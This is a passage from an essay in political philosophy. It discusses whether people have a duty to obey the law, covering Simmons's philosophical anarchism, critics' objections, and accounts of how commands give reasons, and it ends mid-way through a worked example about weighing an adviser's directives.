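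Conscription is one of Simmons's examples of a distinctively political demand. Nobody has a duty to join a particular army just because of where he lives, so a man who receives a call-up notice must ask what the army will do. If it is defending his neighbours from massacre and needs him, his duty to protect people may require him to serve, though that duty would apply equally to a foreigner who could help. If the war is unjust, his duties to the people he would be ordered to kill require him to refuse. Between these extremes he may usually decline, though he should consider who else will suffer. If the army must fill a quota, his refusal may send another man in his place. That gives him some reason to serve, although the state would be responsible for conscripting the other man.

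The last case is a ban on harmless private conduct. Simmons mentions oral sex and smoking marijuana, both of which some states have outlawed. If the conduct harms nobody, prudence is probably the only one of the surviving reasons that applies, and a person who is confident of her privacy may ignore the ban. But someone who buys marijuana from a gang that terrorises its neighbourhood helps fund the violence, and the anarchist can object to that without objecting to the drug.

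### Where the anarchist and the defender of obligation agree

Simmons offers a general rule for predicting such verdicts. The anarchist will give the same practical advice as a defender of political obligation wherever morality independently requires or recommends what the law requires. Their advice will differ mainly where the law forbids harmless conduct, where it imposes specifically political duties, and where disobedience has no dramatic bad consequences for individuals or for the parts of social life they can reasonably count on.

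The third condition makes sense only for conduct that isn't independently wrong. Stealing a bar of chocolate from a supermarket has no dramatic consequences, but the anarchist doesn't recommend it, because the chocolate belongs to someone else. With that qualification, the rule fits all five cases. There is agreement on assault and disagreement on the empty road and the private conduct. Taxes and conscription are mixed, since the law imposes a political duty but other moral reasons sometimes favour doing the same thing.

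Simmons expects a liberal state to have the least trouble with anarchists, because it has the fewest laws that lack an uncontroversial moral justification apart from a duty to obey. A state that regulates religion and private life will have many more such laws.

The legal philosopher Chaim Gans complains that all this leaves anarchism "toothless". He sees an embarrassing gap between the radical claim that no state is legitimate and the moderate advice that follows, and he thinks anarchists hide it by talking about trivial matters like crossing the road at night. Simmons replies that an anarchist could give more radical advice only by denying that assault and widespread misery matter, or by claiming that every state is evil enough to justify tearing society apart. He finds neither believable. He also points out that taxes and military service are not trivial.

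Anarchists and defenders of political obligation disagree even where they give the same advice. A defender thinks that a person who commits an assault wrongs the victim and also fails in a duty to her government or her fellow citizens. The anarchist recognises only the wrong to the victim and to anyone else the assault harms. Gans seems right that this disagreement doesn't affect whether anyone should commit an assault, but a theory of obligation is also supposed to explain why an act is wrong and who has a complaint about it.

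### What an illegitimate state may do

Simmons holds that a police officer can be right to enforce a law even if the state has no right to make binding law. A state that lacks this general right may still have a right to command something on a particular occasion, and it may be morally justified in acting even where it has no strict right to do so. In his later essay, Simmons observes that an act can be justified on balance even if part of it would normally be wrong, as when someone breaks a promise to meet for lunch in order to help a sick friend.

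The political philosopher Fabian Wendt has argued that this combination is unstable. He calls a state illegitimate if it has no permission to enforce its laws, which is the same as having a duty not to enforce them. It is then hard to see how enforcement could be justified. If it never is, the philosophical anarchist should want to abolish the state. If it sometimes is, Wendt says, she has accepted that the state is legitimate and is no longer an anarchist.

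Spafford gives two replies in *A State-Tolerant Anarchism*. The first uses Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who will freeze to death unless she breaks into someone's cabin. She has a duty to stay out, which is why she should afterwards apologise or pay for the damage, but she is still justified in going in. In the same way, a state might be justified in enforcing a law even though it has a duty not to. The second reply is that Wendt's argument is mostly about words. An anarchist can grant that states have permission to enforce some laws, because her claim is that they can't create duties by issuing commands. A bystander may stop an assault, and it would be odd if a police officer standing next to him could not. The officer may do so even if the state that employs him shouldn't exist, just as a trespasser may stop an assault she sees on land she shouldn't have entered.

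The second reply works better for assault. If the officer were like the hiker, he would owe the attacker an apology for restraining him, which nobody believes. The cabin example is more useful for an emergency tax, where a government takes money because lives depend on it, even though people have a claim to keep that money. The hiker owes the owner something for using the cabin, so a state that takes property without a right to it would presumably owe something to the people it taxes, even when it was right to tax them.

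Spafford goes on to argue that anarchists should tolerate states as long as they act justly. He argues against political anarchism, the view that states are unjust because they are states and that people ought to abolish them. Anyone who holds this view has to say what makes a group a state, and Spafford examines twelve possible definitions. If a state must have a monopoly on violence, no government is a state, because gangs operate in every country. If a state is instead any group that tries to prevent violence it hasn't authorised, a single well-meaning anarchist who breaks up fights whenever she can would count as one.

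He thinks the problem is general. Suppose a group counts as a state because of some feature of its structure that doesn't commit it to acting in any particular way. Then there could be a state whose officials never do anything wrong, and it is unclear what would be unjust about it. Suppose instead that a group counts as a state only if it acts unjustly. Then the demand to abolish states amounts to the demand that people stop acting unjustly, which everyone accepts.

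A political anarchist could answer that living at someone else's mercy is itself an injustice, just as a slave has a complaint even against a master who never mistreats him. If so, a well-behaved state could still be unjust because of the power it holds. Spafford does consider a different argument from power, that any group as powerful as a state will in fact end up violating people's rights, so people may have a duty to stop such groups from forming. He accepts that this argument is valid but thinks its factual premise would be very hard to establish.

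Spafford's practical advice is to treat a state as one would treat a person. People who catch a neighbour stealing try to stop the theft, but they don't conclude that the neighbour should cease to exist. Likewise, anarchists should resist a state's unjust acts and leave its other activities alone. This is close to Simmons's weak anarchism, but Spafford considers only whether the state's acts are permissible. Simmons thinks that the state's virtues as an institution also help to determine whether people should oppose it. If a generally decent government unjustly seized a farmer's land, a citizen would have reason on either view to help him resist. Simmons would also have her consider whether the way she helps him will damage courts and hospitals that other people need.

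## Can these reasons replace a duty to obey?

Simmons lists his reasons for compliance partly to show that denying political obligation wouldn't leave people free to do as they please. Senor, in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?* (1987), replies that the reasons are too few and too weak to show this. He concentrates on two of them: the natural duty to support just institutions, and the reason not to upset plans that others have based on one's compliance.

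### Jane and the tax bill

Senor imagines a government, which he calls B, that works much like the government of the United States and seems reasonably just by ordinary standards. One of its citizens, Jane, is an anarchist. She has never agreed to obey B, and she avoids its benefits wherever she can without great inconvenience, so on Simmons's view she has no duty of fair play either. She refuses to pay tax, and B's revenue service sends her reminders and fines her for being late. When she ignores these, it issues a warrant for her arrest, and she serves a substantial prison sentence.

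Simmons seems to have a reason for Jane to pay, since everyone has a natural duty to support reasonably just institutions when this isn't too burdensome. But Senor doesn't see how B can be just. If Jane has no political obligation, B has no right to her money, yet it has jailed her for refusing to pay. Her law-abiding neighbours pay under the same threat and differ from her only in that she resisted. B backs its other laws with threats too. Senor concludes that if nobody has political obligations, every government that punishes offenders is unjust, so the duty to support just institutions never gives anyone a reason to obey.

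Simmons answered in the same year, objecting that Senor had built the case around taxation and ignored the many laws that enforce ordinary morality (reported in Wentzel 2023, *On The Edge of Political Anarchism*). Simmons follows Locke in holding that everyone has a natural right to enforce basic moral rules, by force if necessary. A government consists of people, so it has this right too. B therefore does nothing wrong when it arrests a man for assault, even though it has no right to his obedience.

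Simmons concedes that B acts unjustly when it enforces purely political duties, such as Jane's tax bill, and when it forcibly prevents other people from enforcing moral rules themselves. He denies that these injustices are serious and systematic enough to cancel the duty to support B, because no duty could require people to support only perfectly just institutions. He adds that a right to be obeyed is only one thing that counts in a government's favour, along with protecting rights, making people happier, distributing goods fairly and remaining open to change.

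Simmons is right that an institution can deserve support while treating some people unjustly. A hospital that wrongly bills a few patients may still be a good hospital. But Jane's tax bill differs from an occasional billing error because taxes pay for nearly everything B does, including the police who arrest people for assault. If a neighbour catches a burglar on my street, he doesn't gain a right to charge me for his time. Likewise, a natural right to arrest burglars doesn't include a right to take Jane's money to pay for the arrests.

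A better defence of B is that some taxes may enforce duties people have anyway. Suppose part of Jane's bill pays for food and shelter for people who would otherwise go without, and that she has a duty to help them. Fives argues that the demands of distributive justice can sometimes matter more than respect for a person's autonomy. If so, B may be justified in collecting this part of the bill even though she never agreed to pay it. This wouldn't justify a tax for a military parade, and it leaves open why B, rather than a charity, should collect the money. But it shows that Senor moves too quickly from B's lack of a right to obedience to the conclusion that B is unjust, because much depends on what B makes people do and what it spends their money on.

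### Who may punish wrongdoers?

Senor considers the reply that B's punishments are just if they fit the crime. He objects that a punisher must also have authority over the person punished. If I steal my neighbour's car, another neighbour may not take my boat in retribution, even if losing the boat is exactly what I deserve. He then imagines the victim, the police, a group of vigilantes and a representative of the Boy Scouts of America all appearing at my door to punish me. If the punishment only has to fit the crime, none of them has a better right to punish me than the others, which Senor finds clearly mistaken.

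Anyone who accepts Locke's natural right to punish has to agree that the Boy Scouts could in principle punish me. This is less absurd than it sounds, because once one of the visitors has punished me as much as I deserve, the others have nothing left to punish. They may also have good reason to leave the job to whoever is most likely to find the right person and treat him fairly, which will usually be a court. These considerations explain why vigilantes should normally not punish people themselves, but they don't give the police the special standing that Senor thinks a punisher needs.

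The boat example also suggests that a right to stop or undo a wrong is easier to defend than a right to punish one. Most people would let the second neighbour take back the stolen car and return it to its owner, but far fewer would let him confiscate the boat. Simmons can therefore justify much police work on grounds that most people accept, whereas prison sentences depend on Locke's more controversial claim.

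In a 2012 article, the philosopher Ryan Windeknecht argued that even Locke's right wouldn't justify an illegitimate state in making and enforcing law. Wentzel, who agrees, gives two reasons. First, a state is more than a collection of individuals, so it doesn't automatically have its members' rights. Second, the natural right covers only what Windeknecht calls "bare acts", such as stopping or punishing a rapist. A state that makes a law against rape performs a "political act" by laying down authoritative rules about prohibition and punishment, and about who may create, interpret and enforce those rules.

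Wentzel expects Simmons to reply that a government is a collection of individuals. Simmons could say more. Suppose two hundred people live without a government and forty of them form a watch. They write down which acts they will try to stop, what evidence they will require before detaining anyone, and who will hear complaints about them. The rules bind the forty and make them more careful. It would be strange if they had a right to stop a rapist when they acted haphazardly but lost it once they adopted a procedure.

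The watch would go too far, however, if it fined a villager for refusing to serve on a jury or ordered a rival watch to disband. It would be claiming a right to direct people who had never joined, which the natural right to enforce morality doesn't supply. Windeknecht's distinction therefore weakens the case for courts more than the case for police patrols. Courts compel people to serve as jurors and witnesses, and tax everyone to pay the judges. An illegitimate state may have the right to stop a violent man but lack the right to do much of what a fair trial requires. Simmons could defend some of this coercion as justified on balance, because a trial without witnesses would probably be worse for everyone, including the accused. But he would then be relying on the good that courts do rather than on a right that every person has.

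### Are the remaining reasons too weak?

Simmons says that if disobedience would frustrate plans that people made expecting obedience, this is a reason to obey, even if nobody has a duty to avoid inconveniencing others. For example, government agencies may have budgeted for next year on the assumption that a regular taxpayer will keep paying. Senor doubts that this reason has much force, and asks what sort of moral reason it is if it isn't a duty. Paying might be a kindness beyond what duty requires, but then the reason is a poor substitute for an obligation. Even a real duty not to inconvenience people would be easy to override, because it applies only when complying doesn't seriously inconvenience the person who complies.

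Senor uses the example of Edmund Gettier, who published a short paper in the early 1960s whose counterexamples persuaded most specialists in the philosophy of knowledge that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Gettier upset the plans of many philosophers, who had to repair their theories or look for new ones, but he did nothing wrong. Correcting an error was more important than sparing them the trouble, and if he had kept quiet, he would have missed out on a lasting reputation. Senor thinks Jane is in a similar position. She believes she has noticed something her fellow citizens have missed, and she may feel obliged to change their minds by setting an example. In his view, it is unreasonable to expect her to pay tax merely to avoid disturbing other people's plans.

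The comparison isn't very convincing. Gettier had to publish his counterexamples to correct the error, but Jane can publish a pamphlet against political obligation and still pay her taxes. Her refusal is also poor evidence for her view, since people who just want to keep their money refuse too. And the philosophers who had to revise their theories weren't entitled to Gettier's silence. If many people followed Jane's example and a clinic had to close, its patients would lose medical care, which is much more important than a research plan.

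Simmons replies more generally that Senor has overlooked the natural duties to avoid harming people and to help them. Because these duties already give people strong reasons to do much of what the law requires, Simmons doesn't need to rely much on inconvenience. He accepts that reasons like inconvenience are weak. They may be enough when complying requires no sacrifice, and otherwise a person should weigh them along with all other considerations.

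The two philosophers also disagree about how strong the reasons have to be. Senor says they must have roughly the same force as the obligation they replace. Simmons denies that he ever meant people to be bound as if they had political obligations. He expects some disobedience to be justified, including some refusals to pay tax. If Jane's reasons to pay are weaker than an obligation would have been, that is what his theory predicts.

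Wentzel thinks Senor still has a point, because a philosopher who advises people to support their state in many cases needs reasons strong enough for that advice. But how strong they need to be depends on the law. Senor himself remarks that the duty not to kill innocent people is far harder to override than an obligation to obey traffic laws, if there is one. If political obligations are often slight, fairly weak reasons can match them, and the reasons against killing are strong without any political obligation. The serious test is a case like taxation, where defenders of obligation think citizens have a weighty duty and the anarchist finds reasons of very uneven strength.

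### Does the anarchist bring back the arguments she rejected?

Senor says the anarchist has too few reasons to comply, whereas Gans says she has so many that her view hardly differs from belief in a duty to obey. He accuses her of rejecting the standard arguments for that duty and then relying on them to explain why her view isn't dangerous. For example, Simmons denies that the natural duty of justice creates political obligation, yet he appeals to it when he explains why people should often support a decent state.

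Simmons answers that an argument may fail to establish a general duty and still identify a reason that applies in many cases. Consideration for her neighbours gives a violinist a reason not to practise at midnight. This reason applies on most nights, but it doesn't give her neighbours a right to set her timetable, and it disappears when they go on holiday. Likewise, a duty of justice may give a resident reason to help pay for the courts without giving her any reason to obey a pointless licensing rule from the same legislature. Such reasons don't add up to a duty to obey the law as such, however many there are, because each depends on what a particular law does.

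The disagreement about whom a person owes, which Simmons also cites in his reply, can affect what she should do. Suppose a law requires landlords to give tenants thirty days' written notice, but a tenant has found a better flat and is happy to leave tomorrow. If the landlord owes the notice only to the tenant, the tenant can waive it, provided that nobody has pressured him to agree. A defender of political obligation may say that the landlord also owes compliance to the state or to his fellow citizens, and that the tenant can't waive that duty.

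Gans's accusation would be more damaging to an anarchist who found good independent reasons to obey almost every law, because she would differ from her opponents mainly in how she explained her conduct. Simmons expects such reasons to apply to far fewer laws.

Other critics complain that a view this moderate isn't anarchism at all. *On Philosophical Anarchism* points out that the classical anarchists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries regarded all hierarchical institutions, not just states, as oppressive and therefore immoral. Simmons makes no such claim, so his view does differ from theirs. But this objection concerns only the name, which doesn't affect whether most people have a duty to obey the law.

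### If states have no right to rule, why keep them?

Christopher Wellman, who debated Simmons in a 2005 book, argues that if Simmons is right about political obligation, he ought to be more radical. Wellman objects to Simmons's comparison of the state with a firm, because a firm can confine itself to willing customers, while a state depends on coercing people who never agreed to it. He imagines a "philosophical abolitionist" who says that slaves have no duty to obey their masters but sees nothing wrong with slavery. That position would be absurd, and Wellman thinks it is at least awkward to take the same one about the state.

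In reply, Simmons says that states often coerce people rightfully, as when they enforce basic morality, and that the rest of their coercion does too little harm to justify the misery of a revolution. The slavery comparison also leaves out most of what was wrong with slavery. Masters forced people to work for them and sold their children, which nobody may do to anyone, whereas a police officer who stops a mugging does what any passer-by may do. The comparison is closer for conscription, where a state can force a man to risk his life for a purpose he rejects. But Simmons counts conscription among the demands that people may often refuse.

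In *Against Philosophical Anarchism*, Wendt (2020) thinks that philosophical anarchism is unstable and that the dispute depends on how bad it is for a state to lack authority. If the moral worries about such a state are very serious, Wendt says, we should be political anarchists. If they are less serious, we can say that states don't need authority to be legitimate. The philosophical anarchist needs a fault bad enough to make a state illegitimate but not bad enough to make its enforcement of the law unjustified, and Wendt doubts that there is one.

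*A State-Tolerant Anarchism* suggests one candidate, which is that existing states act as though they could create duties by issuing commands, and this is objectionable because they can't. A residents' association that sends penalty notices to people who never joined, as if they had to pay, does wrong by claiming an authority it doesn't have. Those people can fairly demand that it stop, but they needn't demand that it close the playground it runs. A state might not be able to drop its claim as easily, since some people may comply only because they believe it.

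Wentzel thinks Simmons's own principles lead to a duty to oppose the state. He accepts that people have duties to promote justice and fight injustice. If states continually coerce people without a right to do so, those duties give people reason to resist. The dangers of revolution count against violent or sudden resistance, but Wentzel proposes an "adaptive duty" that people can fulfil through peaceful social and political reform. It would require more of them the more illegitimate their state was. Wentzel also thinks natural duties to help others don't favour the state, because people could carry them out under other forms of social organisation.

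This is probably the best of the radical objections, since it removes Simmons's easiest answer. A campaign to abolish conscription or repeal laws against private drug use needn't cause any upheaval. But a citizen could support both campaigns and still want to keep the state, and Simmons would have no reason to disagree with her. To establish that she should also work towards abolishing the state, Wentzel would need to show that people would be treated more justly without it. Wentzel assumes that an anarchist society would at least coerce people less, but acknowledges that critics doubt whether it could stay free of coercion.

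### Does breaking the law need a special justification?

Murphy claimed in 1995 that people normally ask for an explanation only of lawbreaking, and this is true of many cases. Nobody asks a driver why she kept to the speed limit, but her passengers will want to know why she is doing twice the limit through a village. They ask largely because speeding is dangerous, however, and few people would ask a pedestrian to explain why he crossed an empty road against the light. People also seem to ask for explanations of obedience when it causes serious harm. If an official has deported a family to a country where they face torture, people will want to know why he did it, and will hardly be satisfied to hear that the law required it.

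A modest presumption in favour of the law may still be reasonable. A man who wants to pour old solvent down the drain may see no harm in it, but his town's ban suggests that someone knows of a danger he hasn't thought of. He should probably find out before he ignores the ban. This presumption would be stronger where lawmakers were competent and honest, and he could drop it once he learned that a rule had no good purpose. Murphy's argument may make such caution more attractive, but it doesn't show that the man owes the town his obedience.

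### Is political obligation too obvious to deny?

The last objection, from Klosko, is that belief in political obligation is a fixed point of moral thought, a judgement so secure that we should revise a theory that conflicts with it. Most people, for example, would reject any ethical theory that permitted slavery. If political obligation were equally certain, the failure of every known argument for it would show only that philosophers hadn't yet found the right one.

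Simmons's three replies to Murphy's defence of ordinary belief apply here too: people can feel bound when they aren't, the belief is a theoretical judgement that needs good reasons, and it serves people in power. The last reply is the weakest, because the belief that theft is wrong also serves the interests of the rich, and we don't give it up for that reason. The second is much stronger. Someone may say that everyone has a duty to obey the law, yet see nothing wrong when a friend crosses an empty road against the light. She has to revise either her principle or her judgement about the friend, and it isn't obvious that she should keep the principle. This conflict doesn't arise with slavery, because people who condemn it in general also condemn it in every case they consider.

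The anarchist can also explain why political obligation seems so obvious. When people think about breaking the law, they tend to think of theft, assault or dangerous driving, and she agrees that these are wrong. She has more trouble explaining the widespread conviction that a rich man who evades his taxes wrongs his fellow citizens, even though his share is too small to affect any public service. Simmons can't appeal to the benefits the man has received, since he holds that merely receiving benefits creates no obligation. Anyone who is more confident that the tax evader wrongs his fellow citizens than that Simmons is right about benefits has good reason to reject Simmons's view. They would then have grounds for a duty to contribute to public services, which is much narrower than a duty to obey every law.

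## How can a command change what one should do if nobody has a duty to obey it?

Nobody has a reason to file a tax return by 15 April until a government sets that date. After that, people who ignore the date risk a fine and may delay funding for public services. The law has changed what they have reason to do, and a philosophical anarchist has to explain how without granting that the government has a right to be obeyed.

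### Three ways of giving someone a reason

In *Reason-Giving and the Law* (2011), David Enoch distinguishes three ways in which one person can give another a reason to act. Suppose a man plans to tell a colleague what he thinks of him, and a friend points out that this would sour the atmosphere in their department. The friend has only drawn his attention to a reason he already had, which Enoch calls purely epistemic reason-giving. A directive can work the same way. A sign ordering swimmers to keep out of a lake may be their only evidence that the water is polluted, but their reason to stay out is the pollution.

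A grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a new reason to buy less of it, but she does so only by changing a fact. Her customers already had a general reason to save money, and the higher price turns it into a reason to buy less milk. Enoch calls this triggering. A pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a driver's reason to stop in the same way, and neither he nor the grocer needs to intend to give anyone a reason.

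Threats also work by triggering. Enoch borrows an example in which a dictator's son "orders" you to do something. The boy has no authority, even under his father's rules, but if you refuse, his father will fly into a rage and brutalise innocent people. This gives you a strong reason to do what the boy says, which comes from the reason you always had to protect innocent people.

We use the third way when we make requests. Enoch imagines asking someone to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest her. She had no reason to read it before he asked, and now she has one. He means the request itself to be her reason, and he hasn't pointed out any merit in the draft or offered her anything in return. He calls this robust reason-giving, and he thinks commands may work the same way.

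An anarchist can easily accept epistemic reason-giving and triggering. Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship responds to a trigger, because the captain's orders change what the other passengers will do. Robust reason-giving is harder for an anarchist to accept, because a government usually intends its commands to be reasons in themselves.

### Coordination

Some of the most useful laws trigger reasons by making other people's behaviour predictable. On a road with no rule about which side to drive on, a driver who wants to avoid a collision should keep right if she expects most oncoming drivers to keep right, and left if she expects most of them to keep left. If she has no idea what they will do, she has no reason to prefer either side.

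Now suppose someone announces publicly that everyone must keep right. Each driver hears the announcement, assumes that the others have heard it, and expects them to assume the same about her. Each driver's estimate of *p* rises towards one, which gives her a compelling reason to keep right. She already had a reason to avoid collisions, and the announcement only settled which side she should drive on to avoid them.

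The announcement would work just as well coming from a popular radio presenter, if drivers listened to him. The legal philosopher Jonathan Crowe, whom Kenneth Ehrenberg quotes in *You Might be an Anarchist if …* (2024), concludes that laws of this kind oblige people because they are salient social norms, not because they are laws. Drivers also lose this reason to comply if it is clear that others will ignore the announcement. If a legislature ordered everyone to switch to the left on Monday, and it was obvious that nobody would, a driver would have a reason to break the law, because switching alone would endanger herself and others.

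A tax deadline also coordinates people. Ehrenberg points out that officials can turn a vague duty to support useful institutions into a definite one by specifying how much each person should pay and when. This helps those institutions get adequate support. But the deadline gives each person a weaker reason to comply than a rule about which side of the road to drive on, because one late payer disrupts very little, while one driver on the wrong side may kill someone.

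### Is a request more than a trigger?

Enoch concludes that robust reason-giving is a special case of triggering. Before he asks his colleague to read the draft, it is already true that she will have a reason to read it if he asks. This can mean two things:

- **Wide scope:** she has a reason to (read the draft if he asks).
- **Narrow scope:** if he asks, she has a reason to read the draft.

On the wide-scope reading, she has a conditional reason all along, and his request triggers it. On the narrow-scope reading, she may have no reason until he asks. But the narrow-scope reading alone doesn't explain why his request gives her a reason. If he merely told her that his draft was really cool, she would have no reason to read it, and a complete stranger's request might not give her one either. The natural explanation is that she already had a reason to do him this sort of favour if he asked.

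Enoch considers an alternative from the philosopher Mark Schroeder. Some people believe that having an obligation just is being commanded by God, so they don't need a prior duty to obey God to explain why his commands bind us. But nobody could believe that having a reason to read a draft just is having been asked to by a colleague.

Enoch distinguishes requests from other triggers, such as a rise in the price of milk, by the speaker's intentions. A person who makes a request intends to give the hearer a reason, wants her to recognise this intention, and intends the reason to depend on her recognising it. Suppose the colleague reads the draft only because the head of department overheard the request and would be annoyed if she refused. She has done what he asked, but the request hasn't worked as he intended. It gives her the reason he intends only if she already had a standing reason to do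 as he asks. The dictator's son has all three intentions, but nobody has a standing reason to do what he says, so his order triggers only the reason to protect his father's victims.

Monti (2021), in *Against triggering accounts of robust reason-giving*, objects that this account covers too many cases and can't adequately distinguish robust reason-giving from threats. A gunman, for example, intends to give his victim a reason to hand over her wallet and wants her to recognise this intention, and his threat depends on her recognising it. Enoch could reply that the victim has a standing reason to stay alive but none to do what gunmen tell her. That seems right, but it suggests that the speaker's intentions matter less than Enoch thinks. Requests and threats would then differ mainly in which existing reason they trigger.

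Others think the account is true only of some cases. In a well-known example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, you are standing on someone's foot and he demands that you move. Darwall thinks the demand itself gives you a reason to move, separate from any sympathy you feel. Peter (2015), in *Second-personal Reason-giving*, grants that even this may be a case of triggering. But she denies that every case is, and argues that people's claims on one another still matter when they are uncertain what their other reasons require.

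If Enoch is right, the anarchist and the defender of political obligation can agree about how commands give reasons. Both can say that a traffic law triggers a reason to avoid collisions and that a penalty triggers a reason to avoid being fined. The defender adds that citizens have a standing reason to do what their state tells them, and that every new law triggers this reason too. Simmons denies that most citizens have it. In his view, a government that issues a law is like a man who asks a favour of someone who owes him nothing and then expects her to feel bound to do it.

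Simmons's view would need little change if robust reason-giving is a separate kind of reason-giving after all, because he could say that it requires a relationship most citizens don't have with their state. It would be a bigger problem for Wolff, who thinks an autonomous person could never treat a command as its issuer intends.

### Does the law create any new reasons?

Ehrenberg argues that anyone who accepts the triggering account is committed to Wolff's philosophical anarchism, which he understands as the view that law can't create obligations for people who haven't consented to it. An obligation is a kind of reason, so if the law can't create new reasons, it can't create obligations. On the wide-scope reading, a citizen's reason to do what a law requires already exists with all its force before anyone passes the law, and the law only meets the condition that makes that reason apply.

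Enoch seems to think that states can create duties, and he has suggested that an authority might do this by channelling the force of earlier duties into specific directives. Ehrenberg replies that channelling a duty is different from creating one. He also reports that Enoch has accepted a surprising implication of the theory, that people are born with every reason they will ever have, in conditional form.

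Ehrenberg brings the same charge against two other theories. Some philosophers believe every legitimate practical authority is really a theoretical one. They think a law is like the instruction of a doctor who tells patients to eat an apple a day, and who knows what is good for them but has no right to direct them. Natural law theorists believe human laws get their force from God or reason, usually because they serve the common good. But if the common good already requires people to support a sensible tax scheme, the demand for payment by April gets its force from that requirement.

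The charge depends on how one counts reasons. Suppose a woman who ought to support public services learns that the law requires her to pay £2,000 by April. We could say that she has a new reason, to pay that sum by that date, or that she has the same reason as before and it now requires something more specific. Ehrenberg tries to show only that the theories he discusses require the second description, not that it is correct. Barbara Levenbook, who reviewed his article favourably for the legal website Jotwell in 2025, thinks a critic's best hope is to challenge his assumptions on this point. The critic would need her own account of what makes one reason distinct from another, which Levenbook warns few people are equipped to provide.

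A bigger problem is that this kind of anarchism is compatible with a general duty to obey. If Rawls is right that everyone has a natural duty to comply with just institutions, then every citizen of a just state has a duty to follow its laws. But the force of this duty would come from a principle that applied before any of those laws existed, so Rawls would be an anarchist by Ehrenberg's test. Simmons, who rejects Rawls's theory, therefore can't base his conclusion on the claim that laws only trigger reasons people already had.

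Ehrenberg thinks Raz escapes the charge because of his account of pre-emptive reasons. If the tax law has authority over the woman, she has a reason not to act on objections that the lawmakers should have taken into account, such as its cost to her. Ehrenberg argues that this exclusionary reason is wholly new. The lawmakers had their own reasons for ruling out those objections, but she had no reason to set the objections aside until the law existed.

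This argument is doubtful. A defender of triggering can say that she always had a reason to set such objections aside if a competent authority settled the matter. Ehrenberg answers that this reply assumes the trigger theory. But Raz's normal justification thesis does seem to describe a standing reason of this sort, since it specifies in advance when a person should treat someone else's directives as binding. Enoch similarly reads Raz as explaining which conditional reasons people already have. At most, Raz escapes Wolff's kind of anarchism. Ehrenberg acknowledges that Raz's theory may leave very few cases in which the law has legitimate authority.

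### Commands and testimony

McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, argues that an anarchist like Wolff objects to suspending one's own judgement. A child's scream can give someone a reason to rush to help, and a command is also an event, so the anarchist can't sensibly deny that commands can give reasons. But she denies that a command could give her a reason that requires her to stop judging for herself what to do. She thinks anyone who did this would no longer be responding to reasons at all.

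The same objection applies to belief. Suppose a climate scientist tells a man that human activity is warming the planet. She wants him to take her word for it, even if the weather where he lives seems to be getting colder. If it is irrational to suspend one's judgement, he can't rationally take her word in this sense. He can only treat her statement as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and make up his own mind. McMyler thinks that most philosophers who study knowledge tacitly accept this view of testimony, while most political philosophers reject the matching view of commands. He argues that unless the two cases differ in a relevant way, we should accept both views or reject both. He would reject both, but he doesn't argue for that here.

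The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe points to one possible difference between orders and statements. A soldier can think that an order is mistaken and still carry it out, but nobody can think that a statement is false and still believe it. McMyler replies that a soldier who carries out an order hasn't decided against the action. He may think only that he should have done something else if there had been no order. Likewise, a man may believe his friend's account of a very improbable event while admitting that he wouldn't have believed it without her word. This reply removes only part of the difference, because the soldier can still think that his officer chose badly while he carries out the order, but the man can't believe his friend and still think that she is wrong.

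Anscombe also observed that an authority's decision can make an action right, whereas an expert can't make a statement true by asserting it. McMyler agrees when the authority is solving a coordination problem, since neither side of the road is the right one to drive on until somebody chooses. But other authorities have to find an answer that already exists. An arbitrator ruling on whether a builder broke his contract can get it wrong, just as a scientist can.

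This parallel is awkward for Wolff, who is willing to take an explorer's word about distant places and to entrust his treatment to his doctor. Simmons has much less trouble with it because he can accept that experts, and even some people who give orders, have genuine authority.

### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose the arbitrator rules against the builder because the delivery records show that he finished three weeks late. The builder reads the records himself, concludes that he broke the contract, and then treats the ruling as further proof. If the ruling rests entirely on those records, he has counted them twice. Raz warned against this mistake and used it to argue that authoritative directives give pre-emptive reasons.

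Double counting can lead someone to the wrong decision. A ranger closes a mountain path because of loose rocks. A walker has seen the rocks and gives them a weight of 4 against taking the path. The path is also the quickest way to a friend who needs her help, which she weighs at 6. On these rough figures she should go. But if she adds another 4 because the ranger has told people to keep out, the reasons against come to 8, and she stays away. The path is no more dangerous than she already thought, because the ranger closed it because of the same rocks.

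The order might still give her a good reason to change her mind. If the ranger has seen a crack in the slope above, his order is evidence of a danger she hasn't counted. If he knows that rocks like these fall more often than she supposes, she should give that risk more weight. The order may also trigger reasons unrelated to why he issued it, such as a fine for using the path, or rescuers no longer checking it because they assume nobody is there. She can count these reasons in full.

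So an anarchist can avoid double counting without letting the order replace her own judgement. She has to work out what she can learn from it that she didn't already know, and what it has changed. This is often hard, because people who issue orders seldom list their reasons. If the walker can't find out whether the ranger has seen anything besides the loose rocks, she can't tell how much weight his order should add. On Raz's approach, she would avoid this problem by counting the order and leaving out the rocks, but she would first need grounds to think the ranger had judged them better than she could.

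## When does weighing a directive lead to different conduct from treating it as binding?

The walker who finds the mountain path closed by a ranger's order could treat the order as pre-emptive and not act on her own judgment about the rocks. She could instead weigh it, counting whatever she learns from the order and whatever it changes along with everything else she knows. Or she could turn back out of habit, as she does at most closed gates, and stop to think only if something looks wrong, such as a notice dated last winter.

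These are policies for making decisions, and none of them settles whether she has a duty to obey. Philosophers usually agree that other concerns can outweigh any obligation to obey the law, as Ehrenberg (2013) notes, so someone who accepts the duty may still weigh a directive against those concerns. Fives (2023), in *On the Pluralist Critique of Authority*, discusses pluralists who think people can have a duty to obey the law without having to defer to anyone's judgement, although he rejects their case against authority.

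An anarchist may treat some directives as pre-emptive because she knows she judges the subject badly. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, argues that Raz's normal justification thesis gives people reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate, not reason to believe that it is. In her example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member could follow the ban without judging its merits, because the club runs better that way, and still doubt that the board has any right to direct her.

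### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the choice of policy affects what someone does. A woman makes 100,000 decisions, each between two options that are equally likely to be right. An adviser who is right 95% of the time tells her which to choose. Her own judgement is right 70% of the time, except in one case in ten, where she thinks she is 99% likely to be right. Their errors are independent.

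If she always follows the adviser, she gets 95.0% of the decisions right.

If she weighs his advice against her own judgement, she still follows him in the 90,000 ordinary cases. When they disagree in one of these, either he is right and she is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or she is right and he is wrong, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. He is therefore right in about 89% of their ordinary disagreements. In the 10,000 cases where she feels confident, she follows herself. If her confidence is accurate, her overall score is

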